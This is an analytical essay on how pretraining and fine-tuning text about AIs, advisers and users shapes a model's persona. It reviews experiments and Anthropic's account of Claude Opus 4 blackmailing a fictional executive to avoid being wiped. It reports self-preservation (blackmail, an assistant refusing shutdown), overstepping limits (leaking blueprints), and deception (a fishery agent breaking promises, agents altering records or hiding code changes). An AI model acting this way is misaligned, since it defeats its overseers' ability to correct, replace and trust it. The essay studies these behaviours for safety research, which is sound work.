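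Disapproval in training text can help if it is consistent. Minder and colleagues reported preliminary results in which regularly pairing problematic texts with moral commentary made a 1.7-billion-parameter model safer, even in situations that its post-training had not covered. The commentary appeared throughout pretraining, whereas the code experiment attached brief warnings to a small amount of text used later in training.

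The safest way to count portrayals is to score each document by what the AI in it ends up doing, whatever the writer thinks of it. An article saying that AIs report their mistakes and don't hide them would count as favourable. A transcript of an AI lying to its overseers would count as hostile even under a headline condemning the lie, and at nearly full weight if the code result carries over. Much of what AI safety researchers write would also count as hostile, although its purpose is to prevent the behaviour it describes.

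A bare denial, with no description of what AIs do instead, fits neither case, and none of these experiments tested one on its own. Until someone does, people counting portrayals could score such documents both ways and report the range. Suppose a corpus has 200 hostile documents, 250 friendly ones and 100 bare denials. If the denials count as friendly, the hostile share is 200 ÷ 550, or 36%. If they count as hostile, it is 300 ÷ 550, or 55%, so the scoring choice alone determines whether most of the documents count as hostile.

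## Text that a model connects with itself

Turner's hypothesis assumes that a model applies training text about AIs to itself. A synopsis of a film about a murderous robot is text about an AI, but a model trained as a polite assistant may have far more in common with a patient librarian in some other story than with the robot. If a model learns mostly from characters that resemble its own persona, a count of documents about AI will include some text that hardly affects the model and leave out other text that does affect it.

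### Phrases in the assistant's own voice

*Who Put the I in AI?* gives the most direct count of text in which an AI speaks as itself. Its author searched for fixed phrases in two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and in two of OLMo 2's post-training sets, one of example conversations and one of preference pairs. The Pile was compiled before chatbot transcripts were common on the web, while Dolma contains some. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens, rounded to whole numbers for the post-training sets.

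| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0.00 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "I am a language model" | 0.00 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
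| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, and it is about 9,500 times as dense in the example conversations as in Dolma. "I don't have time" is more common in the web text, as expected of human writing. The sizes of the post-training sets are estimates based on four characters per token, and a plausible error in that estimate would change the rate of 2,664 by only about 10%. The indexed version of Dolma also differs somewhat from the mixture OLMo 2 trained on. Neither problem matters much given a 9,500-fold difference.

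The gap is much smaller in absolute numbers. Dolma has 2.6 trillion tokens, so 0.28 per billion is roughly 730 occurrences, compared with about 1,700 in the example conversations and 2,600 in the preference pairs. The author had expected the base model to pick up the assistant's way of talking from the transcripts in Dolma. She gave the model the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and tracked the probability that the next word would be "feelings". It was 0.0013 after four trillion tokens of pretraining and 0.25 after 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations. The conversations came after pretraining and were also far denser in such phrases, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase was due to density and how much to position in training.

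The author distinguishes between text that depicts a speaking machine and text in which a machine is the speaker. When a robot in a novel refuses to open a door, the model learns to write the robot's line as one part of a story. In a training conversation, the whole reply is the machine's, and the model learns to produce it whenever the format calls for the assistant's turn. Phrases such as "the chatbot said" occur 1,415 times in Dolma, 138 times in the Pile and once in the two post-training sets. The single occurrence means little, because sets that small would contain only about 0.6 at Dolma's rate. The evidence for the distinction therefore comes from the density of first-person phrases in post-training and from what the models wrote.

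For that part, the author gave small Pythia and OLMo 2 models the same 40 test items at many points in training. She divided the number of continuations in which the model described itself as an AI by the number that mentioned an AI in the third person. The ratio was 0.008 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 0.065 for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model and 1.95 for the finished OLMo 2 assistant. The OLMo 2 base model wrote about chatbots in 29% of its continuations, but 74% of the passages in which it wrote as a chatbot came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot.

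A prompt that tells a base model it is an AI may work much like the opening of a story about an AI. If so, the base-model results of Tice and colleagues show how the model expects such a character to act, which is worth knowing but is different from the model having a settled view of itself.

Even the finished assistant identified as an AI only under some conditions. When the author removed the markers showing whose turn it is to speak, the three post-trained versions described themselves as AIs in 5–7% of answers, down from 31–34%. When she asked the finished assistant for its own diary entry, it described a human day, with river walks and birdsong, in 24 of 25 attempts. When she asked for a fictional AI's diary, it described an AI's day in 12 of 25 attempts. So a model writing as "I" can draw on human diaries as easily as on text about machines. These models are tiny, though, and commercial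 assistants have much more post-training, which may give them a steadier identity.

The table shows where text in the assistant's voice is concentrated, but not what character that text gives the assistant, because the phrase counted, "As an AI language model," is neither hostile nor friendly.

### Human characters that resemble the assistant

*Story Imprinting* tests which characters an assistant comes to resemble after training on stories whose characters are all human. A language model wrote each story as a dialogue between someone seeking help and someone giving it, then added narration. Each training example was a user's request for a story, followed by the story, so none showed an assistant behaving as the characters do. The researchers tested the trained models in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

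In this work, training on 100 stories about a vengeful adviser led GPT-4.1 to give harmful advice to 16% of rude users. This result is uncertain because another model played the users, and some of the harmful advice may have come from the assistant giving in to an angry user and withdrawing a sensible warning. The researchers therefore wrote fixed conversations in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, the user mentions a serious reaction to the painkiller naproxen and later asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen. GPT-4.1 trained on the 100 stories almost never recommended the unsafe option. After 2,000 such stories, a third of the training set, it did so between 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the scenario. Kimi-K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, was more easily affected, with rates of 3% to 22% after only 100 stories.

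In the experiments on resemblance, the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half with a helpful, polite adviser and half with a rival type of character. In half of the stories about each type, the other person tells the character not to do something. The polite adviser then starts talking about bees, and the rival starts talking about crows. Because the habit is arbitrary, an assistant that brings up bees when a user says "don't" must have picked it up from the stories about the polite adviser. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one is easier to learn.

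The assistant took on the polite adviser's habit more often than the rival's in all five comparisons. The gap was widest when the rival was dismissive and unhelpful. In that comparison, the adviser's animal appeared in about 50% of conversations and the rival's in about 10%. The gap was narrowest when the rival was polite but asked for help instead of giving it, with the adviser's animal at about 30% and the rival's at about 20%. The other three rivals were a sarcastic adviser, a saboteur who only seemed helpful, and a peer who both asked and answered questions.

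The models had still learned the rival's habit. When a system prompt (an instruction that sets up the conversation) told the assistant to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's animal. Stories about characters unlike the assistant can thus have little effect on its usual behaviour but still affect it when it takes on a different persona. This matters for safety because people trying to make a model misbehave often start by asking it to play someone else.

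The pattern was much the same in DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which had no post-training as an assistant. The researchers used a few sample dialogues to set up a helpful or a dismissive persona, and each persona mostly took on the habits of characters that resembled it. The effect was substantially weaker when they mixed the stories with text resembling a pretraining corpus. That mixture is closer to the training data that a count of portrayals is meant to describe.

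Characters can differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. For example, a sarcastic adviser might also speak in shorter sentences. The last set of stories avoids most of this problem because all the advisers came from the same stories, with a placeholder for the name of a university on a cup or sweatshirt. The researchers filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or MIT, or a less prestigious one, such as Middle Tennessee State. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite advisers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other advisers' habit in 21.7%. Nobody trained GPT-4.1 to describe itself as a Yale graduate, and few people would have listed this among its traits, so someone scoring documents by hand for their resemblance to the assistant would probably have missed the connection.

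Opinions transferred in a similar way, though less clearly. In one set of stories, characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, while the others argued for helping people alive today. After training, GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random and 21.1% when the elite characters argued for the present. On questions about which of two charities to support, however, the stories with randomly assigned universities raised the future-focused share from 16.3% to 69.2%, so training on the debates changed those answers more than which characters made which argument.

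In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced the human characters with AIs, and the assistant did not take on their traits significantly more than it had taken on those of people. They conclude that how a character behaves matters more than whether it is a machine. This finding poses the biggest problem for a count of AI portrayals, but it is also the least documented. The researchers give no figures, so it is more a reason to run the experiment properly than a result to rely on.

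### Descriptions of the people who use AI

A conversation with an assistant also includes a user, and *Social Priors* examines what happens when a model reads that users are kind or exploitative. The study took 1,625 ordinary uses of AI from public reports. In one, a researcher asks for a summary of a field. For each use, a model wrote matching documents for four imagined worlds, where most people use AI to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate goals or simply to get a task done. The researcher in the first world wants to make findings accessible to the public, but in the second wants to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. Each world had 12,358 training documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, totaling about 11 million words.

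The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on each world. They then had the models play a trust game, in which the model starts with $10 and can send some of it to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may send some back. When the record showed that the other player had exploited ten previous partners, the models trained on exploitative users sent a person 8 cents on average. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The models trained on kind users sent about $4.30 to the person and $5.40 when the device decided. So the first group had learned to distrust people rather than to be cautious with money in general.

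In another test, the models trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. They also scored highest on a test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

The most striking results come from a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone caught and talk about it. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons, so five catches of 10 tons can continue indefinitely. Groups of five original Qwen models kept the fishery going for the full 12 months in all five runs. The researchers then replaced one agent:

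| Text that the replacement agent trained on | Groups that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| Users who help others | 14 of 15 |
| Users who exploit others | 0 of 15 |
| Users who exploit others, with little about how the AI behaves | 0 of 15 |
| Misaligned AIs, from the data of Tice and colleagues | 5 of 15 |

The agent trained on exploitative users took 23 tons on average in the first month, while everyone else took 10. It planned to mislead the others in every run, and it caught more than it had promised in 82% of the months that followed a promise. The agent trained on text about misaligned AIs rarely planned to mislead anyone and often described its own catch as cooperative.

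The table's third row is the most important for counting portrayals. The researchers regenerated the documents about exploitative users, using instructions and filters to suppress descriptions of the assistant's behaviour. The new documents portray AI as a tool that people misuse, so someone scoring them for hostile portrayals of AI would mark nearly all of them neutral. Yet the model trained on them ruined every fishery it joined. Adding five million such documents to a web corpus would leave its ratio of hostile to friendly AIs unchanged.

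The comparison with misaligned-AI text is less even than it looks in the table. The tests are about trusting and cooperating with people, as are the documents about users, but the documents from Tice and colleagues are about AIs that escape oversight or deceive their developers. The order might well be reversed on the misalignment questions, but nobody gave those to all the models. Training on documents also damaged the models in ways unrelated to content. Even groups made up entirely of models trained on documents about kind users lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs. Groups made up entirely of models trained on documents about misaligned AIs or exploitative users collapsed every time.

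Two control models trained on emotional accounts of good and bad luck didn't learn to suspect users, so the grim tone of the documents about exploitative users probably didn't cause the suspicion. The model's beliefs changed even when those documents made up only 1% of the training tokens and web text the rest. It then endorsed the claim that most users are exploitative 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after web text alone. The amounts it sent in the trust game varied much less regularly with the dose.

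The models trained on exploitative users seem to have learned more than distrust. A model that merely distrusts its users should help less with openly malicious requests, but these models helped more, scoring 0.27 on a scale of assistance where the original model scored 0.03. They may have picked up some of the users' character, much as GPT-4.1 took on that of the advisers in the stories, or they may have come to treat malicious requests as normal. The results fit either explanation, and they differ somewhat between models. In OLMo 3.1, a single agent trained on exploitative users had a similar effect on the fishery, but half the groups of original OLMo models also collapsed without such an agent.

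### The theory that would explain these results

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, which describes the assistant as one of many characters a model can simulate, would account for much of this. It predicts that training on an example in which the answer *y* follows the prompt *x* will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*.

The rule explains a well-known result in which training a model to insert security holes into code made it express a wish to harm people. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, writing it is only following instructions, and the wider change in the model's character mostly disappears. The code is almost the same in both cases, but it gives different evidence about the person writing it.

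One way to put the theory in symbols is

P(act) = sum over personas of P(persona) × P(act given persona),

where P(persona) is the probability that the assistant is that character. Pretraining text affects both terms. A story about a rogue machine teaches the model how such a machine behaves, which is the second term, and makes it slightly more plausible that an AI is that kind of character, which is part of the first. Post-training then changes the first term by providing evidence about who the assistant is.

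This predicts how much counts should matter. Suppose that text about AI makes a hostile persona 60% likely and a friendly one 40% likely before post-training, and that the example conversations are 100 times as likely to come from the friendly persona. The odds of a hostile persona would then become 60 to 4,000, a probability of about 1.5%. Doubling the weight of the hostile text would make the odds 120 to 4,000, or about 2.9%, an increase of about 1.4 percentage points.

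A hostile persona that hides its intentions, however, would behave just as well in the example conversations as the friendly one, so the conversations provide no evidence against it, and its probability stays at 60%. If the theory is right, a count of portrayals should therefore provide very little evidence about open hostility and more about characters who behave well only while it suits them. These figures are invented, and they assume that training strictly updates probabilities, which Marks and colleagues think is a somewhat stronger claim than the evidence supports. Still, the reasoning suggests that any count should put stories about machines that pretend to be helpful in their own category.

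The theory allows the assistant to be based on both humans and machines. Marks and colleagues expect machines to matter because one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the assistant is an AI. They cite internal features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa that are active during conversations with users. They also cite research that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that runs from the assistant and helpful professionals, such as human advisers, to characters very unlike the assistant. This axis already exists in base models. That fits the stories about advisers well, since the assistant became more like the characters that were already closest to it.

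Other results fit less well. *Story Imprinting* trained models to answer a request for a story with a story. Any good assistant would do this, whatever its character, so by the rule above the examples provide almost no evidence about who the assistant is, yet training on them changed the assistant. No group of people in the pretraining text is likely to combine politeness with a sudden interest in bees, so the model can't have selected a ready-made persona with both traits either.

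The researchers suggest a simpler mechanism. When a story's adviser hears "don't", the model is in some internal state, and training links that state to talk of bees. If the model is in a similar enough state when a real user says "don't", it talks about bees there too. What transfers then depends on how similar the internal states are, and requires no judgement about the assistant's identity. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because Marks and colleagues already accept that plain statements about an assistant can change how a model acts. For example, a model that had only read that Pangolin answers in German did so itself. A story about polite advisers might work as a weaker statement of this kind, about everyone who resembles them.

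What would refute the theory is harder to say. Marks and colleagues write that behaviour extremely unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against it. But when they discuss such behaviour, such as models insisting that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they attribute it to a limited model playing the character badly. Human-like behaviour then supports the theory, while inhuman behaviour usually doesn't count against it. The explanation of the insecure-code result has a similar weakness, because it came after the result. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so someone could have used the same theory to predict a sloppy but kind assistant.

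One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments is a better challenge to the theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised a task the model likes if a coin landed heads and one it dislikes if the coin landed tails. When the model completed the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model it came from gave the two outcomes about equal odds across many versions of the test. The theory places the assistant's preferences in the assistant's character alone, but here they influenced text that was supposed to come from the user. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles how much of a model's behaviour its personas explain.

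A more useful test for counting would be to predict in advance which of several characters will influence the assistant. If characters unlike the assistant influenced it as much as characters like it, resemblance would be useless for weighting the counts. In the five comparisons between advisers and their rivals, the characters more like the assistant had more influence, at least when the text was short stories added at the end of training.

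### How much resemblance could change a count

Suppose a corpus contains 600 documents about hostile AIs and 400 about friendly ones. Counting only those, 60% are negative. The corpus also contains 10,000 documents in which one person advises another, and in 1,000 of them the advice does harm. The formula from the start, which divides the weighted negative documents by the total weight, can include them too. A weight of 1 for the friendly AIs and the human advisers, and 0.2 for the hostile AIs, gives

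(600 × 0.2 + 1,000) ÷ (600 × 0.2 + 400 + 10,000) = 1,120 ÷ 10,520, or about 11%.

The 0.2 comes from the comparison between polite and dismissive advisers, where the rival's habit appeared about a fifth as often. The other figures are invented. Leaving out the human advisers but keeping the lower weight for hostile AIs gives 120 ÷ 520, or 23%. The same corpus yields 60%, 23% or 11%, depending on whether the counter weights portrayals by resemblance and includes the human advisers.

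A restricted count can also err in the opposite direction. A corpus with few hostile machines but many reports of fraud by chatbot users would look safe, even though such reports can make a model distrustful and deceptive. Web text probably contains a growing number of these reports, since AI companies now regularly publish accounts of how criminals misuse their products.

Text about AI can still matter. In the filtering experiment, simply telling a model that it was an AI assistant raised its misalignment rate noticeably, but only if it had been trained on ordinary text about AI. The stories about angel-like beings also worked better when the prompt told the model it was one of those beings. Both results suggest that a model will apply text to itself when the prompt connects the two. This makes counts harder to interpret, because the connection depends on the prompt as well as the corpus.

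### Measuring resemblance

To apply the method of the adviser stories to a corpus, a researcher would sort its characters into types, write stories in which each type has its own arbitrary habit, train a model on the stories and record how often the assistant shows each habit. The ratios between these rates could serve as weights. They would be about 0.2 for a dismissive character relative to a polite one, 0.67 for a polite person who seeks help relative to one who gives it, and 0.44 for an adviser from a less prestigious university relative to one from an elite university.

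These ratios come from comparisons between two types at a time, and nobody has checked whether they can be multiplied together. A dismissive adviser from Middle Tennessee State might have a weight of about 0.09 (0.2 × 0.44), but only if the two differences act independently. Every comparison also needs at least two training runs, one with each assignment of habits. Because mixing in ordinary text weakened the effect in the base model, the weights might also differ in pretraining.

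A cheaper method would be to compare a model's internal activity when it reads about a character with its activity when it answers as the assistant. Anthropic has identified what it calls persona vectors, patterns of activity in a model's network that control its character traits. If **a** is the average activity for the assistant and **c** the average for a character, their similarity is

similarity = (**a** · **c**) ÷ (|**a**| |**c**|),

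which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A researcher could calculate this for millions of documents without training anything.

It is unclear whether the number would predict behaviour. In *Social Priors*, all four kinds of training moved the model away from the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis, and the documents about exploitative users moved it farthest. But when the researchers limited that movement, the model's beliefs about users stayed the same and the money it sent hardly changed. Pushing the model along a direction that combined many roles and traits changed the average transfer by at most 9 cents. A similarity measured along directions like these could miss whatever produced the effect. Before using it to predict behaviour, researchers would need to check it against the habit experiments, to see whether the assistant takes after the characters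 with the highest similarity.

A model's answers about which characters it resembles are unreliable, though asking would be the easiest method. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports that the finished OLMo 2 assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. A question about resemblance would probably be just as sensitive to its wording. Occasionally, a model's answer does agree with other evidence. The paper on the university experiment reports that ChatGPT often answers MIT when asked where it would have gone to university.

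Each of these weights would hold for only one persona. In another of the story experiments, the rival adviser was sarcastic, ended his replies in French and answered in lists. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt one by one, the assistant took on more of the rival's habit and less of the ordinary adviser's. Companies deploy the same model under thousands of system prompts, so the same corpus would need different weights for a cheerful tutor than for a blunt coding agent.

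## Anthropic's explanation of Claude's blackmail in tests

The experiments described so far measured how text affects behaviour, whereas Anthropic started from its models' behaviour and named the text it believes caused it. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs of one simulated test. In May 2026, Anthropic attributed this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If the company is right, this is the best-known case of such portrayals shaping a commercial model.

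### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes a model playing Alex, an AI agent that reads a company's email and can send messages without human approval. Its instructions are to serve American interests above all. The emails show that the company is adopting a more global outlook and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a system that shares the company's new aims. They also show that Johnson is having an affair. Opus 4 usually threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

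The researchers deliberately ruled out alternatives to blackmail. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive is out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agree with him. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often. The 96% blackmail rate therefore comes from a situation built to produce blackmail, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

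The test combines two pressures, the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. The researchers also tested each one alone. For the goal conflict, they used another scenario, in which the model was guaranteed not to be replaced and could leak secret blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal. The table gives rates out of 100 runs for eight of the 16 models.

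| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was a single run of Llama 4 Maverick.

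### Anthropic's account of the cause

Anthropic published its explanation in a technical post, *Teaching Claude Why*, and a shorter public version with the same title. In the technical post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Other training, such as training for ability, might have generalised badly. Or safety training might have left gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the third is largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat with no agentic tool use.

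They explain the fallback in two steps. The model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, then acts as it expects an AI in such a story to act. It "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction, they write. Anthropic's later statements were firmer. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed that text portraying AI as evil was "the original source" of the behaviour. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the behaviour "primarily" the result of such text. The technical post puts gaps in safety training first, which neither headline mentions.

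One piece of evidence comes from a related test in which the model can sabotage cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used other, randomly chosen names, though it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model behaves worse when it detaches from the character that safety training gave it.

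The rest of the evidence comes from attempts to reduce the misbehaviour. In some experiments, researchers trained a base model on additional documents, then on a small, general set of chat transcripts. The documents included fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, none of which were based on blackmail or the other tests. Only 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour significantly. In other experiments, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on further example conversations. The table shows the main results, where "three tests" means the average of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

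| Added training | Measured on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the AI resists similar temptations (30 million tokens) | Three tests | 22% | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | Three tests | 22% | about 3% |
| More of those answers (85 million tokens) | Three tests | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | Three tests | 22% | about 1% |
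| Documents about the constitution, plus positive fiction | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

The last row has a different starting point and a different test, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

These stories worked better than the novels that Tice and colleagues tried. Another set of about 12,000 stories, added to the other documents, cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, far shorter than the novels, and narrated how the AI reached its decisions, which fits the idea that density matters. But the two studies also used different models, and Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what made the stories work. They wanted the stories to show good "mental health", such as an AI setting boundaries or handling criticism calmly, though they accept that any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well.

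### From remedy to cause

A training method can suppress a behaviour without being related to its cause. The advice conversations are the clearest example. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they contain no story about an AI in danger. Yet they reduced misbehaviour by at least as large a proportion as the documents and fiction did. This result doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because it lacked practice at giving advice.

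A piece of evidence supports a hypothesis only as far as it is more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals:

odds after the experiment = odds before × P(result if hostile AI text was the cause) ÷ P(result if something else was)

Suppose positive stories have a 90% chance of helping if hostile AI text caused the blackmail, and an 80% chance if something else did, since a story about an honest AI shows the model how to act either way. Learning that the stories helped should then raise someone's confidence in the hostile-text explanation only from 50% to about 53%. These figures are invented, but there is no obvious reason for the two chances to differ much.

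There is fairly good evidence for the first part of Anthropic's claim, that the behaviour comes from pretraining and post-training failed to remove it. The comparison model in the document experiments apparently had only pretraining and a little general chat training, and it still blackmailed in 65% of runs. Extensive reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to be necessary for the behaviour.

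The evidence that reinforcement learning did not contribute is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues rule it out partly because misbehaviour kept falling when they ran reinforcement learning on smaller models. But those runs used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, while the rival hypothesis was about the rest of Claude's training, including the hard problems that the AI Futures Project suspects of producing power-seeking.

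There is very little evidence for the second part of the claim, that the responsible pretraining text is about evil AIs. The name experiment shows that the model behaves differently outside the Claude persona, but not whether the other persona came from films about robots, safety essays or thrillers about people. Human blackmailers are common in fiction, and they often act to save themselves. Anthropic's 2025 report also raises the possibility of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair simply because the emails mention it. A model could learn that habit from any well-made plot, and a count of AI portrayals would miss nearly all of those plots.

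Three experiments could separate these explanations. One would add stories about equally principled human employees, matched in length and style to the AI stories. If they worked as well as the AI stories, the benefit would not depend on correcting the model's picture of AI. Another would add stories about hostile AIs and check whether blackmail rises. Kutasov and colleagues report neither experiment. The third and most direct would remove the suspected text before pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did for text about AI in general. Their result makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, though their models were far smaller and were tested only on choosing between written options.

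### Other companies' models and the scenario itself

Models from every developer in the 2025 study misbehaved in at least some cases. This fits Anthropic's explanation, since they presumably learned from much the same web text, but they also took the same test, which could explain the similarity. The researchers had tuned the scenario on Claude models and were surprised at how well it worked on the others.

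The explanation accounts less well for the differences between models. Rates of blackmail under both pressures ranged from 0% to 96%, and among Anthropic's models they ranged from 10% for Haiku 3.5 to 96% for Opus 4. Nearly identical corpora can't account for a spread that wide. Post-training or general ability probably does, since a weak model may not infer that the affair gives it leverage. Counting the hostile portrayals in each corpus would therefore be a poor way to predict which model blackmails most.

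The results for single pressures also suggest that a conflict of goals can be enough to cause harmful behavior. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, which is the part of the scenario closest to a film about a rogue computer. But when its goal conflicted with the company's and there was no threat of replacement, it leaked documents in 99% of runs, and Opus 4 did so in 57%. When the researchers tested Opus 4 with eight different goals, the leak rate ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for individual autonomy. If the model were acting out a fixed idea of how AIs behave, its leak rate would presumably depend less on its goal.

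A model's stated reasons for blackmail don't show whether it was pursuing its assigned goal or imitating its training text. One transcript includes the argument that decommissioning would end the model's ability to serve American interests, so it must prevent the wipe. An agent pursuing that goal could work this out for itself. But AI safety writers have published the same argument for decades, so a model imitating them would also produce it.

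The scenario and the training text can both be causes. Removing the two pressures stopped the blackmail, so the behaviour depends on the situation. That result doesn't explain why models respond to the situation with blackmail when they could accept the decision. Something in their training must cause that response.

The researchers also told Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation. If the model blackmails because it thinks it is writing a thriller, one might expect more blackmail in the runs it called an evaluation. However, a model that suspects a test also has a reason to behave well, and Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its answer.

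### How far the improvement goes

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version of its technical post, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. The technical post adds that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Later models may also have read about the test, so the researchers ran their experiments on models pretrained before Anthropic published it.

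Kutasov and colleagues also say that they can't fully explain why their methods work, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios. In a 2026 follow-up that used simulated workplaces, Anthropic researchers described new failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code. The improvement on blackmail is real, but it could have happened even if the theory about fiction is false, so it doesn't show that the theory is true.

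### Tracing a reply back to documents

Training data attribution could test that theory more directly, because it estimates which training documents made a particular output more likely. Influence functions are its classic form. A document's score is

score = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the training penalty on that document, ∇φ is the direction of change in the model's weights that makes the behaviour more likely, and H describes how the penalty curves around the trained model. The score is high when learning a little more from the document would push the weights towards the behaviour.

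The 2023 study *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied this to a reply much like the reasoning in the blackmail test. A user asked an early Anthropic assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". The two highest-scoring passages, about HAL 9000 and the man facing a snake, were the ones Schoen raised in his comment on Turner's essay. The paper's full list confirms that the snake passage has nothing to do with AI.

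The HAL passage comes from the sequel, *2010*, and isn't a simple case of a hostile machine either. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, the study's lead author, Roger Grosse, noted that HAL isn't trying to prevent a shutdown there but expressing human-like feelings such as loneliness. Of the other eight passages in the top ten, three feature a machine as a character: a chatbot whose script has it deny having fear, a household assistant that locks its owner in for his own good, and a visiting alien machine that answers questions from the public. The other five include an argument about consent to medical procedures and a story about a truck dealer. Someone counting hostile AIs would find one clear example, the household assistant.

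Two other replies fit Anthropic's explanation better. In one, the assistant said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. In the other, it planned to make paperclips without limit. For both, the top passages for the large model were almost entirely nonfiction articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. One explains why a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its off switch. If the same held for blackmail, safety researchers' writing would matter more than films. The researchers who traced the replies found no near-copies of the assistant's sentences in the training data, so they concluded that it was probably imitating that data at a high level of abstraction.

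Even a reliable top ten would not identify the kind of text responsible. The influence in the study was spread over many passages, so a category's total effect depends on all its members:

total influence = number of documents × average score

As an invented example, suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents about hostile AIs, with an average attribution score of 0.02, and two million about people trying to survive, with an average of 0.0005. The scores total 200 for the first group and 1,000 for the second, though the ten highest-scoring documents might all be about hostile AIs. Attribution therefore needs a count of documents as well as their scores.

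The researchers also searched only part of the pretraining corpus, and they calculated the scores on pretrained models, while the replies came from an assistant with later training. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, 2025) found that influence functions generally perform poorly on these models. This is partly because of errors in approximating H and, more fundamentally, because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. A 2024 version of the paper suggests that earlier successes probably depended on which cases were studied.

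### Checking attribution by retraining

The best answer to such doubts is to remove the high-scoring documents, retrain and see whether the behaviour changes. In September 2026, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* for emergent misalignment, the kind of wider change in character that followed training on insecure code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 unrelated or loosely related questions. Another model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned.

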